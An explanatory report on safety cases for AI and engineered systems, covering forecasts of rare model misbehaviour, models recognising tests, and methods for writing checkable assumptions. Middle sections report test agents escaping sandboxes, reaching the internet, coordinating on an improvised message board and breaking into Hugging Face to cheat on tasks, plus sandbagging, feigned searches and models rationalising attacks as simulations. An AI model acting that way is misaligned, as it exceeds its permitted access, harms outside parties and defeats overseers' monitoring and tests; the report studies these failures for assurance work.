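Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare behaviour without running billions of tests. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". Measuring it gives testers information even about queries that have so far produced only harmless answers.

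Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that in many cases

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and then use the formula for much larger values of *n*.

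Suppose, with invented figures, that *Q* is 10⁻⁶ for *n* = 100 and 10⁻⁴ for *n* = 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst of the original 1,000.

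To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of queries asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Over all their settings for this task, they came that close 72% of the time, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the queries, underestimated the probability 72% of the time.

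Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term also gave accurate forecasts. Forecasts were also accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match how it acts.

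The method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on queries from a different distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users use models in new settings. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from a thousand tests to a billion requests is a millionfold increase, so the formula would have to hold well beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

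### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues take their usage profile from a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release, which they then measure with the same grading model.

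The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers, which are only some of them, the replay was right 92% of the time. The difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

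The replay did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the comparison that Williams and colleagues registered in advance showed no overall advantage. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favoured the simple forecast. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

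The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The main cause was a difference between the replay system and the real service, which OpenAI says it has since corrected. If the replay system had copied the service perfectly, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold.

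Forecasts were still useful when based on older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. In ordinary chat, then, rates of fairly common misbehaviour seem to stay roughly the same when usage changes moderately.

There is much less evidence for other uses. The main study left out business customers, programs that connect to the model directly, the programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do.

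Tool calls are hard to replay because the responses depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of similar tool calls, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

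The study could still miss rare failures. It could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion. Developers could replay more of the riskiest conversations and then weight the results by how common each kind of conversation is, as in the weighted average for the trip system. But replaying old conversations may never reveal failures that depend on tools nobody had at the time.

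### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This is true of a trip system, because it cannot distinguish a simulated pump failure from a real one, but an AI model can often detect when it is being tested and may then behave differently.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own tests and conversations and asked it which were tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

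A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning. In tests for hidden goals and cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. According to the monitoring model, this reasoning was also more likely to affect its decisions in these tests than in the replayed conversations. On every measure, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

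A model's ability to recognise tests could mislead an assessor, as another example with invented figures shows. A model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves one time in a hundred in situations it classifies as real. In 3,000 tests, it would fail to recognise only about 30, and it would have a 74% chance of passing all of them. The assessor would then claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate of misbehaviour was below one in a thousand, when it was close to one in a hundred. Running 30,000 tests would probably reveal about three failures, leading the assessor to estimate a rate of one in 10,000, which is even further from the true rate.

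In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believed (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Models might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not they are instructed to. That would undermine an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to help attackers. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it can only imperfectly measure whether models recognise them, so an assessor cannot simply correct the results for recognition.

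Replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues. But the most dangerous situations are so rare that there may be no real conversation to replay, in which case testers have to invent one.

### The Hugging Face incident

Developers test a model's hacking ability with some of its safeguards switched off to find out the most it can do. The argument that such a test is safe relies on the environment assumption that the model cannot reach anything outside the test.

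That assumption failed in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a hacking test escaped their isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed them to. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. The environment gave them no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026), but they got online anyway.

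Other assumptions failed too. The agents, separate copies of the models working on different tasks, were supposed to work independently, but they improvised a message board and shared what they found. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks, which made up 93% of those discussed on the board.

In late May a team at OpenAI noticed warning signs: an agent was using the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant these signs were, and testing resumed after repairs. A security alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, which had begun breaking into Hugging Face's servers about a week earlier.

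At Anthropic, a similar assumption failed because of a configuration mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which an outside partner's test environment was open to the internet. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the earliest case, from January 2026. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

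A model can also cause harm by mistaking the real world for a test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, and then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In a letter from the US Congress to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office cited this episode and complained that the company had begun its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

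### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's new approach. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has added further barriers between the models and the outside world. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get through those barriers. OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone, and it also monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

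OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a recording of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

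A new incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked, but the assumption that the environment was closed failed again. One detected case also cannot show what share of such cases the system detects, because nobody can count the ones it misses.

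OpenAI describes its protections as layers, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. But the layers may share an assumption. Monitors work best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do, and the graders that Williams and colleagues used to look for deception often depend on this too. If future models learn to hide their intentions, the forecast before release and the monitoring afterwards could both fail. The two legs of the trip-system argument had a similar weakness, because both relied on one engineering study.

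### How developers word the remaining risk

Anthropic has published the most explicit statements about the risk that remains. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The words "not fully negligible" matter because analysts usually stop examining a risk once they have called it negligible.

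In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). "Misalignment" here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A reader can't compare such a rating with a threshold like one in a million a year without knowing what probability "low" stands for.

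Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the new rating, builds its argument from eight claims. One is that the company's list of threats is sufficient, which makes completeness a separate claim, as Rushby recommends. The report also argues that misalignment that is already known, or that appears only in certain contexts, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside customers' use than through use inside the company.

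The most important claim may be that undiscovered, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence. Anthropic takes its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones each as evidence that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two arguments about training each as evidence that it is "somewhat unlikely". The four together can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. If models recognise tests, that weakens both the evidence from current tests and any evidence from earlier models that came from similar tests.

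Assumptions about deployment can also fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. An assessor who assumed during those months that the filters covered all use would have been wrong.

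OpenAI is more cautious about the term "safety case". Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that each new level of ability makes AI models more complex in ways that are hard to argue about as rigorously as aircraft or reactors. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's governance framework defines a systemic risk partly by what a model could "foreseeably" cause, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. This definition excludes harms that nobody could foresee, which are the hardest to deal with for a general-purpose model.

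In early 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out a pilot assessment with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start running without permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the results, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the main finding was that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but not make them hard to shut down. The assessment did not cover subtler ways in which AI might undermine human control.

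### The case for proceeding and the objections

The developers argue that they can proceed safely if protections improve as fast as the models do. OpenAI says it pauses training or delays a release when it needs more time, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It also expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, which limits what a single company could achieve by stopping.

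Outside reviewers have partly supported Anthropic's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February conclusion about an earlier model rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model did too well on most tests for them to be informative.

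A review's value depends on what the reviewers could see. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the November review, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

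Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a model is safe because the developer found no serious problem before release. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but their safety case also rests on design decisions made throughout development to prevent harm. OpenAI's plan to require safety documentation before it continues a major training run partly addresses this objection.

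David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him arguing that rules will not help without a stronger safety culture.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model.

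## Writing assumptions so that they can be checked and withdrawn

Almost nothing could disprove the assumption "The system will be used as intended", because it doesn't specify the intended use or who would notice a different one. To be able to withdraw a safety claim in time, an operator has to write down beforehand what observation would undermine it.

### Rewriting a vague assumption

In the trip-system case, "used as intended" depends on an unstated condition about valves. Of the 4,600 simulated demands, 230 involved leaking valves, so the tests support a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence only while leaking valves cause no more than 5% of real demands. If the operator wants some margin, another 230 tests with leaking valves would take about 19 hours at Sizewell B's speed, and the claim would then hold until the share passes 10%.

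The share itself is hard to monitor, because at a reactor with one demand a year it would take decades to detect that leaking valves had become twice as common. The operator therefore needs to count something that happens more often and would change first, such as the small leaks that inspectors find on their rounds. The full assumption, with invented figures, might read as follows.

| Part | What the operator writes |
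| --- | --- |
| Statement | Leaking valves will cause no more than 10% of demands on the trip system. |
| Measured quantity | Small valve leaks that inspectors find each quarter |
| Range | Seven or fewer (the average has been three) |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Reason for believing it | Leaking valves caused 20 of the last 400 demands at 40 similar reactors, and inspections here show no upward trend. |
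| Claims that depend on it | The trip system's pfd is at most 0.001, with 99% confidence; the risk estimate for the whole plant |
| Owner | The head of valve maintenance, who reports the count to the safety manager |
| Response | At eight leaks, the safety manager suspends the pfd claim until engineers have recalculated it. |

The limit of seven is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. If leaks occur independently and average three a quarter, the count will reach eight by chance in about 1% of quarters. If the share of demands caused by leaking valves rose to 20%, and small leaks increased in step, the average would be about 14 and the count would reach eight in 97% of quarters. A rise to 10% would trigger the response in only 30% of quarters. Acting at six leaks would raise that to 61%, but would also cause a false alarm in 8% of quarters. All these figures assume that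 small leaks and serious ones increase together, and that assumption also needs evidence.

### Ways to record it

Many engineers draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines. Its diagrams have boxes for claims and evidence, and separate boxes for context and assumptions. A reader can see which claim an assumption belongs to, but an assumption doesn't need any evidence beneath it, so the argument looks complete whether or not anyone has checked the assumption.

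Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) try to fix this in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, using the insulin pump described earlier as an example. One context box defines "routine use" for different patients and places. The definition doesn't show that patients will use the pump that way, so Fenn and colleagues link the box to a separate claim that use will stay close enough to the definition throughout the pump's life. In hospitals, the evidence for this claim is written procedures and audit reports. At home, it includes training for the parents of diabetic children and records of follow-up every three months. The people who run the training and audits can also see which safety claim depends on their work.

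Bloomfield and Rushby use a "side-claim" to state a condition that must hold before the other premises can establish the conclusion, such as the completeness of a hazard list. A side-claim needs evidence like any other claim, and the argument is unfinished without that evidence. But their method has a loophole, because an engineer may mark an unsupported claim as an assumption, and that branch of the argument then counts as complete.

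Developers of self-driving vehicles can record assumptions about the surroundings in an operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives one for a self-parking car. It defines heavy rain as at least 0.77 centimetres an hour, the thickest fog as visibility below 60 metres, and low speed as less than 31 kilometres an hour. The car can compare its sensor readings with such limits as it drives, but its sensors cannot detect whether a mechanic skipped an inspection.

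Precise limits can still be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also had a computer learn limits from simulated drives. For some conditions at 60 kilometres an hour, two of the resulting rules contradict each other on whether the car is inside its domain.

A limit on use also needs enforcement. The British Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), tells project managers to consider how those affected will learn of a limit, how anyone will enforce it, whether it creates new hazards, and whether several limits might interact badly. They should also plan how to remove the limit.

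Analysts can record an assumption as an open defeater, which means treating it as an unanswered objection. They attach it to the step it threatens, and the claim it affects and every claim above it then count as "unsupported". Bloomfield and Rushby don't count those claims as false, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails. The analysts then have to answer the objection, repair the argument or knowingly accept the doubt.

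### A defeater or an assumption with a probability

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can survive two faults. Its designers could add the assumption "there will never be more than two faults" and give it a probability of 99.9%. If the other doubts in the argument total 5.5%, the new total is 5.6%. A manager cannot tell from that figure that part of the doubt concerns a third fault that might destroy the aircraft and part concerns a missing signature on a test report.

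Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record the third fault as a defeater because that is "a more explicit recognition of the concern". But once analysts accept a residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby leave it out when they calculate confidence in the argument, because they consider its risk insignificant. The reported doubt would then go back to 5.5%. They also give a separate formula that adds up the residual doubts to get an upper bound on the chance of a false conclusion. It seems safest to keep the defeater in the argument and also include its probability in any total that managers use.

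Barrett and colleagues apply this approach to AI and classify doubts about the outside world separately, as "contextual doubt". The developer can't remove these doubts by improving the system, but can manage some of them by monitoring the safety case after release.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

Nobody can watch every assumption in a large safety case equally closely. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, suggest tracing what depends on each one. An engineer puts a cross over an assumption in the diagram, then follows the links to the claims that rely on it and up to the higher-level claims those support. Their example is a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety case may assume that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, which would put every claim that relies on the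 warning in doubt.

Tracing shows which claims are affected but not by how much. To find that out, analysts use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time and recalculating the result. In the two-legged trip-system argument, for example, the combined doubt was about 2.5%, and both legs relied on the same engineering study.

| Part of the argument | Doubt about it | Combined doubt if that figure doubles | Combined doubt if that part fails |
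| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared engineering study | 2% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Rest of the testing leg | 5% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Rest of the analysis leg | 10% | 3.0% | 6.9% |

The conclusion depends most on the study, even though the assessor has the least doubt about it. An operator who considered only the size of each doubt would start with the analysis leg, where success would help least.

Shared weaknesses can be harder to see when the argument has dozens of branches. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, 2025) began studying the problem after someone found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, but the diagram of the argument showed no link between those tests.

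Hobbs and colleagues took an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, and added details such as authors, approvers, equipment and approval times to the evidence. Their program detected that a fictional engineer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report within three hours. It then reduced confidence in everything else she had approved, including almost all the test reports, and confidence in the main claim fell by 67.68%.

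That percentage is far too precise, since it depends on the confidence figures people entered and on how far the program lowered them. It is still a good reason to check Green's work before the system goes into service. But the list of things that evidence might have in common is endless, as Hobbs and colleagues admit, and their program can find only the connections somebody thought to record.

### Assumption-based planning

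Both methods start from assumptions that are already written down. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), from the American research organisation RAND, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making or had not expected to fail. RAND had developed a way to look for such assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Few organisations list everything they take for granted, so planners search documents, interview staff and observe how the organisation works, as Dewar, Builder and colleagues explain in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993).

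Planners then ask whether each assumption is important and whether it is vulnerable. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly were it false, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the planning period. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's later book on the method, calls important assumptions "load-bearing". A reactor's safety case relies heavily on the boiling point of water, but no plausible event will change it. The name of the company that services the valves could easily change, perhaps without affecting any safety claim. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, such as the one about leaking valves.

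Planners define a signpost for each of these assumptions, an event or threshold that shows the assumption is becoming more vulnerable, such as the eighth valve leak in a quarter. They also look for "shaping" actions, which help keep the assumption true, such as replacing old valves, and "hedging" actions, which prepare for its failure. Running 460 more tests with leaking valves would be a hedging action, because the pfd claim would then hold even if such leaks caused 20% of demands. To find hedging actions, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done.

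A signpost should also be hard to fake, especially when it tracks an assumption about attackers, who may want the operator to believe that nothing has changed. Faking is of little concern when the assumption is about equipment such as valves.

Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judged theirs by whether planners found it useful, and by 1993 some parts of the Army had used it. This is weak evidence that the method prevents surprises, but asking which assumptions are load-bearing and vulnerable takes little effort.

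### Indicators in service

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses "safety performance indicators" to connect measurements to claims in the safety case. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the claim tied to that indicator is in doubt. Lagging indicators count past harm or failures, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as how often a car's vision system produces uncertain results, can give earlier warning.

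An indicator also needs an "exposure", the time or number of uses that the measurement covers. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the invented example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. If the markings are hard to see, a safeguard should disengage the vision system. The safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests. The operators later relax it to get aircraft off the runway faster, and it fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations.

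When Denney and Pai combine the new results with the old ones, the safeguard's estimated success rate falls from 75% to 71%. The markings also appear to be obscured more often. Together, these changes raise the chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 per taxi operation, although the risk stays in the "low" category. If the operators also delay the emergency brake, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original. Even at that rate, more than 4,000 taxi operations would pass, on average, before the first accident, so checking the safeguards reveals the change much sooner than counting accidents would.

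The threshold in this example is too sensitive, however. Denney and Pai allow two failures in ten operations, but a safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of such samples, so crossing it is weak evidence of a change. Their advice to keep the original definition of a failure after operators relax a safeguard is better, because otherwise the relaxed safeguard would seem to be working well.

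Denney and Pai call the gradual loosening of safeguards "practical drift" and distinguish it from changes in the surroundings, such as worse weather. Indicators can detect both. Managers can correct drift by restoring the safeguard, but a change in the weather may mean restricting where the aircraft operates. Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli had already proposed in 2015 that engineers keep revising a safety case using operating data, an approach known as a dynamic safety case.

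### Revising confidence while the system runs

Herd and Heinemann's method makes some of these revisions automatically. They tested it on software that looks for traffic cones in a simulated roadworks zone. Before the simulation, the software had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of about 96%. During the simulation, a monitor examined ten video frames at a time and counted a violation for each frame in which the software missed at least half of the nearby cones.

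Ordinary counting would react slowly to a problem. Five bad frames out of ten, added to the earlier results, would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.5%. Herd and Heinemann wanted a method that builds confidence gradually but reduces it at once after a violation. They divide the assessment of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For *r* good frames and *s* bad ones,

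belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method combines these values with the earlier assessment of the claim, which reduces the uncertainty. If there were violations, it then moves some of the belief to disbelief as an extra penalty. In the simulation, the software missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped when this happened and then slowly recovered.

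The penalty is a deliberate departure from the usual rules for updating probabilities, so a belief of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the claim is true. The belief value can trigger a review, but an assessor should not use it in the law of total probability. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although neighbouring groups may show the same cones in the same light.

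The monitor has two more serious weaknesses. It counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long stretch of empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector. It also requires the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies, but a car on a real road has no count of the cones it missed. An engineer would have to use an indirect sign, such as disagreement between the camera and another sensor, and show that it rises when the software misses cones.

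### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers of general-purpose AI who sign it to sending the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. The report must justify why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable and describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold". This document is the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, released in July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

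The report must also explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. Signatories agree to leave a safety margin for things such as later improvements in the model's abilities, tests that fail to bring out everything it can do, and users who get around the safeguards. They agree to monitor the model after release, partly to check whether the report needs updating. If the risks are no longer acceptable, they may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

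These commitments cover most of what a checkable assumption needs, but the one about failure conditions doesn't require a measured threshold or a named owner. A developer might write only that the justification would fail "if users found new ways to misuse the model". A more useful statement would be: "Filters against biological weapons screen at least 99.9% of exchanges on every platform with access to the model. The head of safeguards checks this daily, and the justification no longer holds if the figure falls below that on any platform."

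Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. The figure for those platforms would have been zero from the first day, but the check would have worked only if someone had included those platforms in the list.

### Events that give no warning

Monitoring can detect a rare event only after it has begun. Suppose the chance of a certain accident rises from one in 100,000 a year to one in 1,000 a year. A plant would still have a 96% chance of running for another 40 years without one, so its owner could monitor for the accident throughout and never learn that the risk had risen a hundredfold. Leading indicators help if smaller problems come first, as they may with valves, but a new kind of attack may have no visible early stage.

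Signposts can include new knowledge as well as events. When TEPCO raised Fukushima's design tsunami height in 2002, it could have committed to taking interim precautions if any serious calculation gave a much higher wave. It would then have had to act in 2008, when its own estimate exceeded 15 metres, even though experts were still arguing about the model. TEPCO would have needed to define "serious" in advance, because it later dismissed that estimate as hypothetical.

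Even a quick warning is useless if the harm happens before anyone can respond. Ariane 5 broke up less than 40 seconds into its launch sequence, too soon for anyone to revise an assumption about its trajectory. Similarly, if an attacker could use an AI model to do serious damage within an hour, and the developer needs a day to take the model offline, a promise to withdraw it does not protect against the first attack.

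## Setting bounds on the risk when an assumption may be false

If harm can occur before anyone can respond, the operator needs a limit on the risk that holds even when some assumptions are wrong. Assessors can calculate the worst result consistent with their beliefs and the operating record. Designers can also arrange the system, or how people use it, so that a failure does little damage.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

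In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which expresses their beliefs about the pfd by giving a probability to every range of values from 0 to 1. They then update it with test results. Hardly any assessors have beliefs that detailed, so they usually fill the gaps with a convenient mathematical curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the curve adds beliefs that no evidence supports, and that the conclusion can depend heavily on them when tests reveal few or no failures.

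Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires an assessor to state only the few beliefs they are prepared to defend. Salako, Strigini and Zhao describe the steps in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021). The assessor chooses a question, such as how confident to be that the pfd is below 0.001, and a formula for how likely the observed results would be at each pfd. The assessor then states the beliefs that the earlier evidence justifies. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the worst answer to the question.

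Suppose the assessor of the trip system is 90% sure, from the code analysis and the development records, that its pfd is at most 0.0001. The assessor asserts nothing else, and wants to know how confident to be in the required limit of 0.001 after *n* clean tests. In the worst compatible prior, the 90% sits at exactly 0.0001, the top of its range, where a clean run is least likely. The other 10% sits just above 0.001, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then

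0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 99% after about 2,700 tests, whereas an assessor with no opinion beforehand needed 4,600. An assessor who was only 10% sure at the start would need about 7,500. The same formula gave the self-driving car requirements of 69 million miles for a confident assessor and 476 million for a doubtful one.

The bound *x* + *y* − *xy* assumes that if the claim is wrong, the system has a pfd of 1, but a single success rules that out. If the assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 0.001, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand starts at 0.011. After 100 further demands without a failure, it falls to about 0.00104, because a much worse system would probably have failed by then. If the doubt is about the simulator, these have to be real demands. At one demand per reactor per year, collecting them would take a century with one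 reactor or a year with 100 identical ones.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much choosing a prior for convenience can reduce the testing that seems necessary. An assessor who treats every pfd as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. The paper then keeps only three facts about that prior, which are the probabilities it gives to a pfd below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits those facts, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

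### A claim about a period instead of a rate

A regulator may care less about a vehicle's accident rate than about whether it will have an accident next year. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how far ahead an accident-free record can support such a prediction. They use self-driving vehicles as their example and call any event that the assessor wants to avoid a "mishap".

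The assessor makes one assertion, that there is a probability *P* that the system has no design fault capable of causing a mishap. As with any claim of no faults, the assessor can then be at least *P* sure of a clean record, however long the vehicles operate. After *n* clean trips, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is

(*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*)

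where *q* is the chance of a mishap on each trip if the system does have a fault. Nobody knows *q*, so the assessor takes the value that gives the lowest answer. If *q* were large, a mishap would probably have happened already, and if it were tiny, none would be likely in the next *m* trips. The worst value is therefore somewhere in between. For *P* = 0.9 and a future period five times as long as the past one, it is about 0.37/*n*, and the chance of a clean future is 94%. Raising *P* to 0.92 brings that to 95%.

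The strength of a prediction depends only on the ratio of future to past operation, so 10,000 trips without a mishap can support a prediction about the next 50,000. The same assessor would need about 500 million such trips to be 95% confident that the mishap rate is below one in a billion. To make that claim, the assessor has to rule out systems that are only slightly worse than the limit, even though they would almost certainly complete the next 50,000 trips safely.

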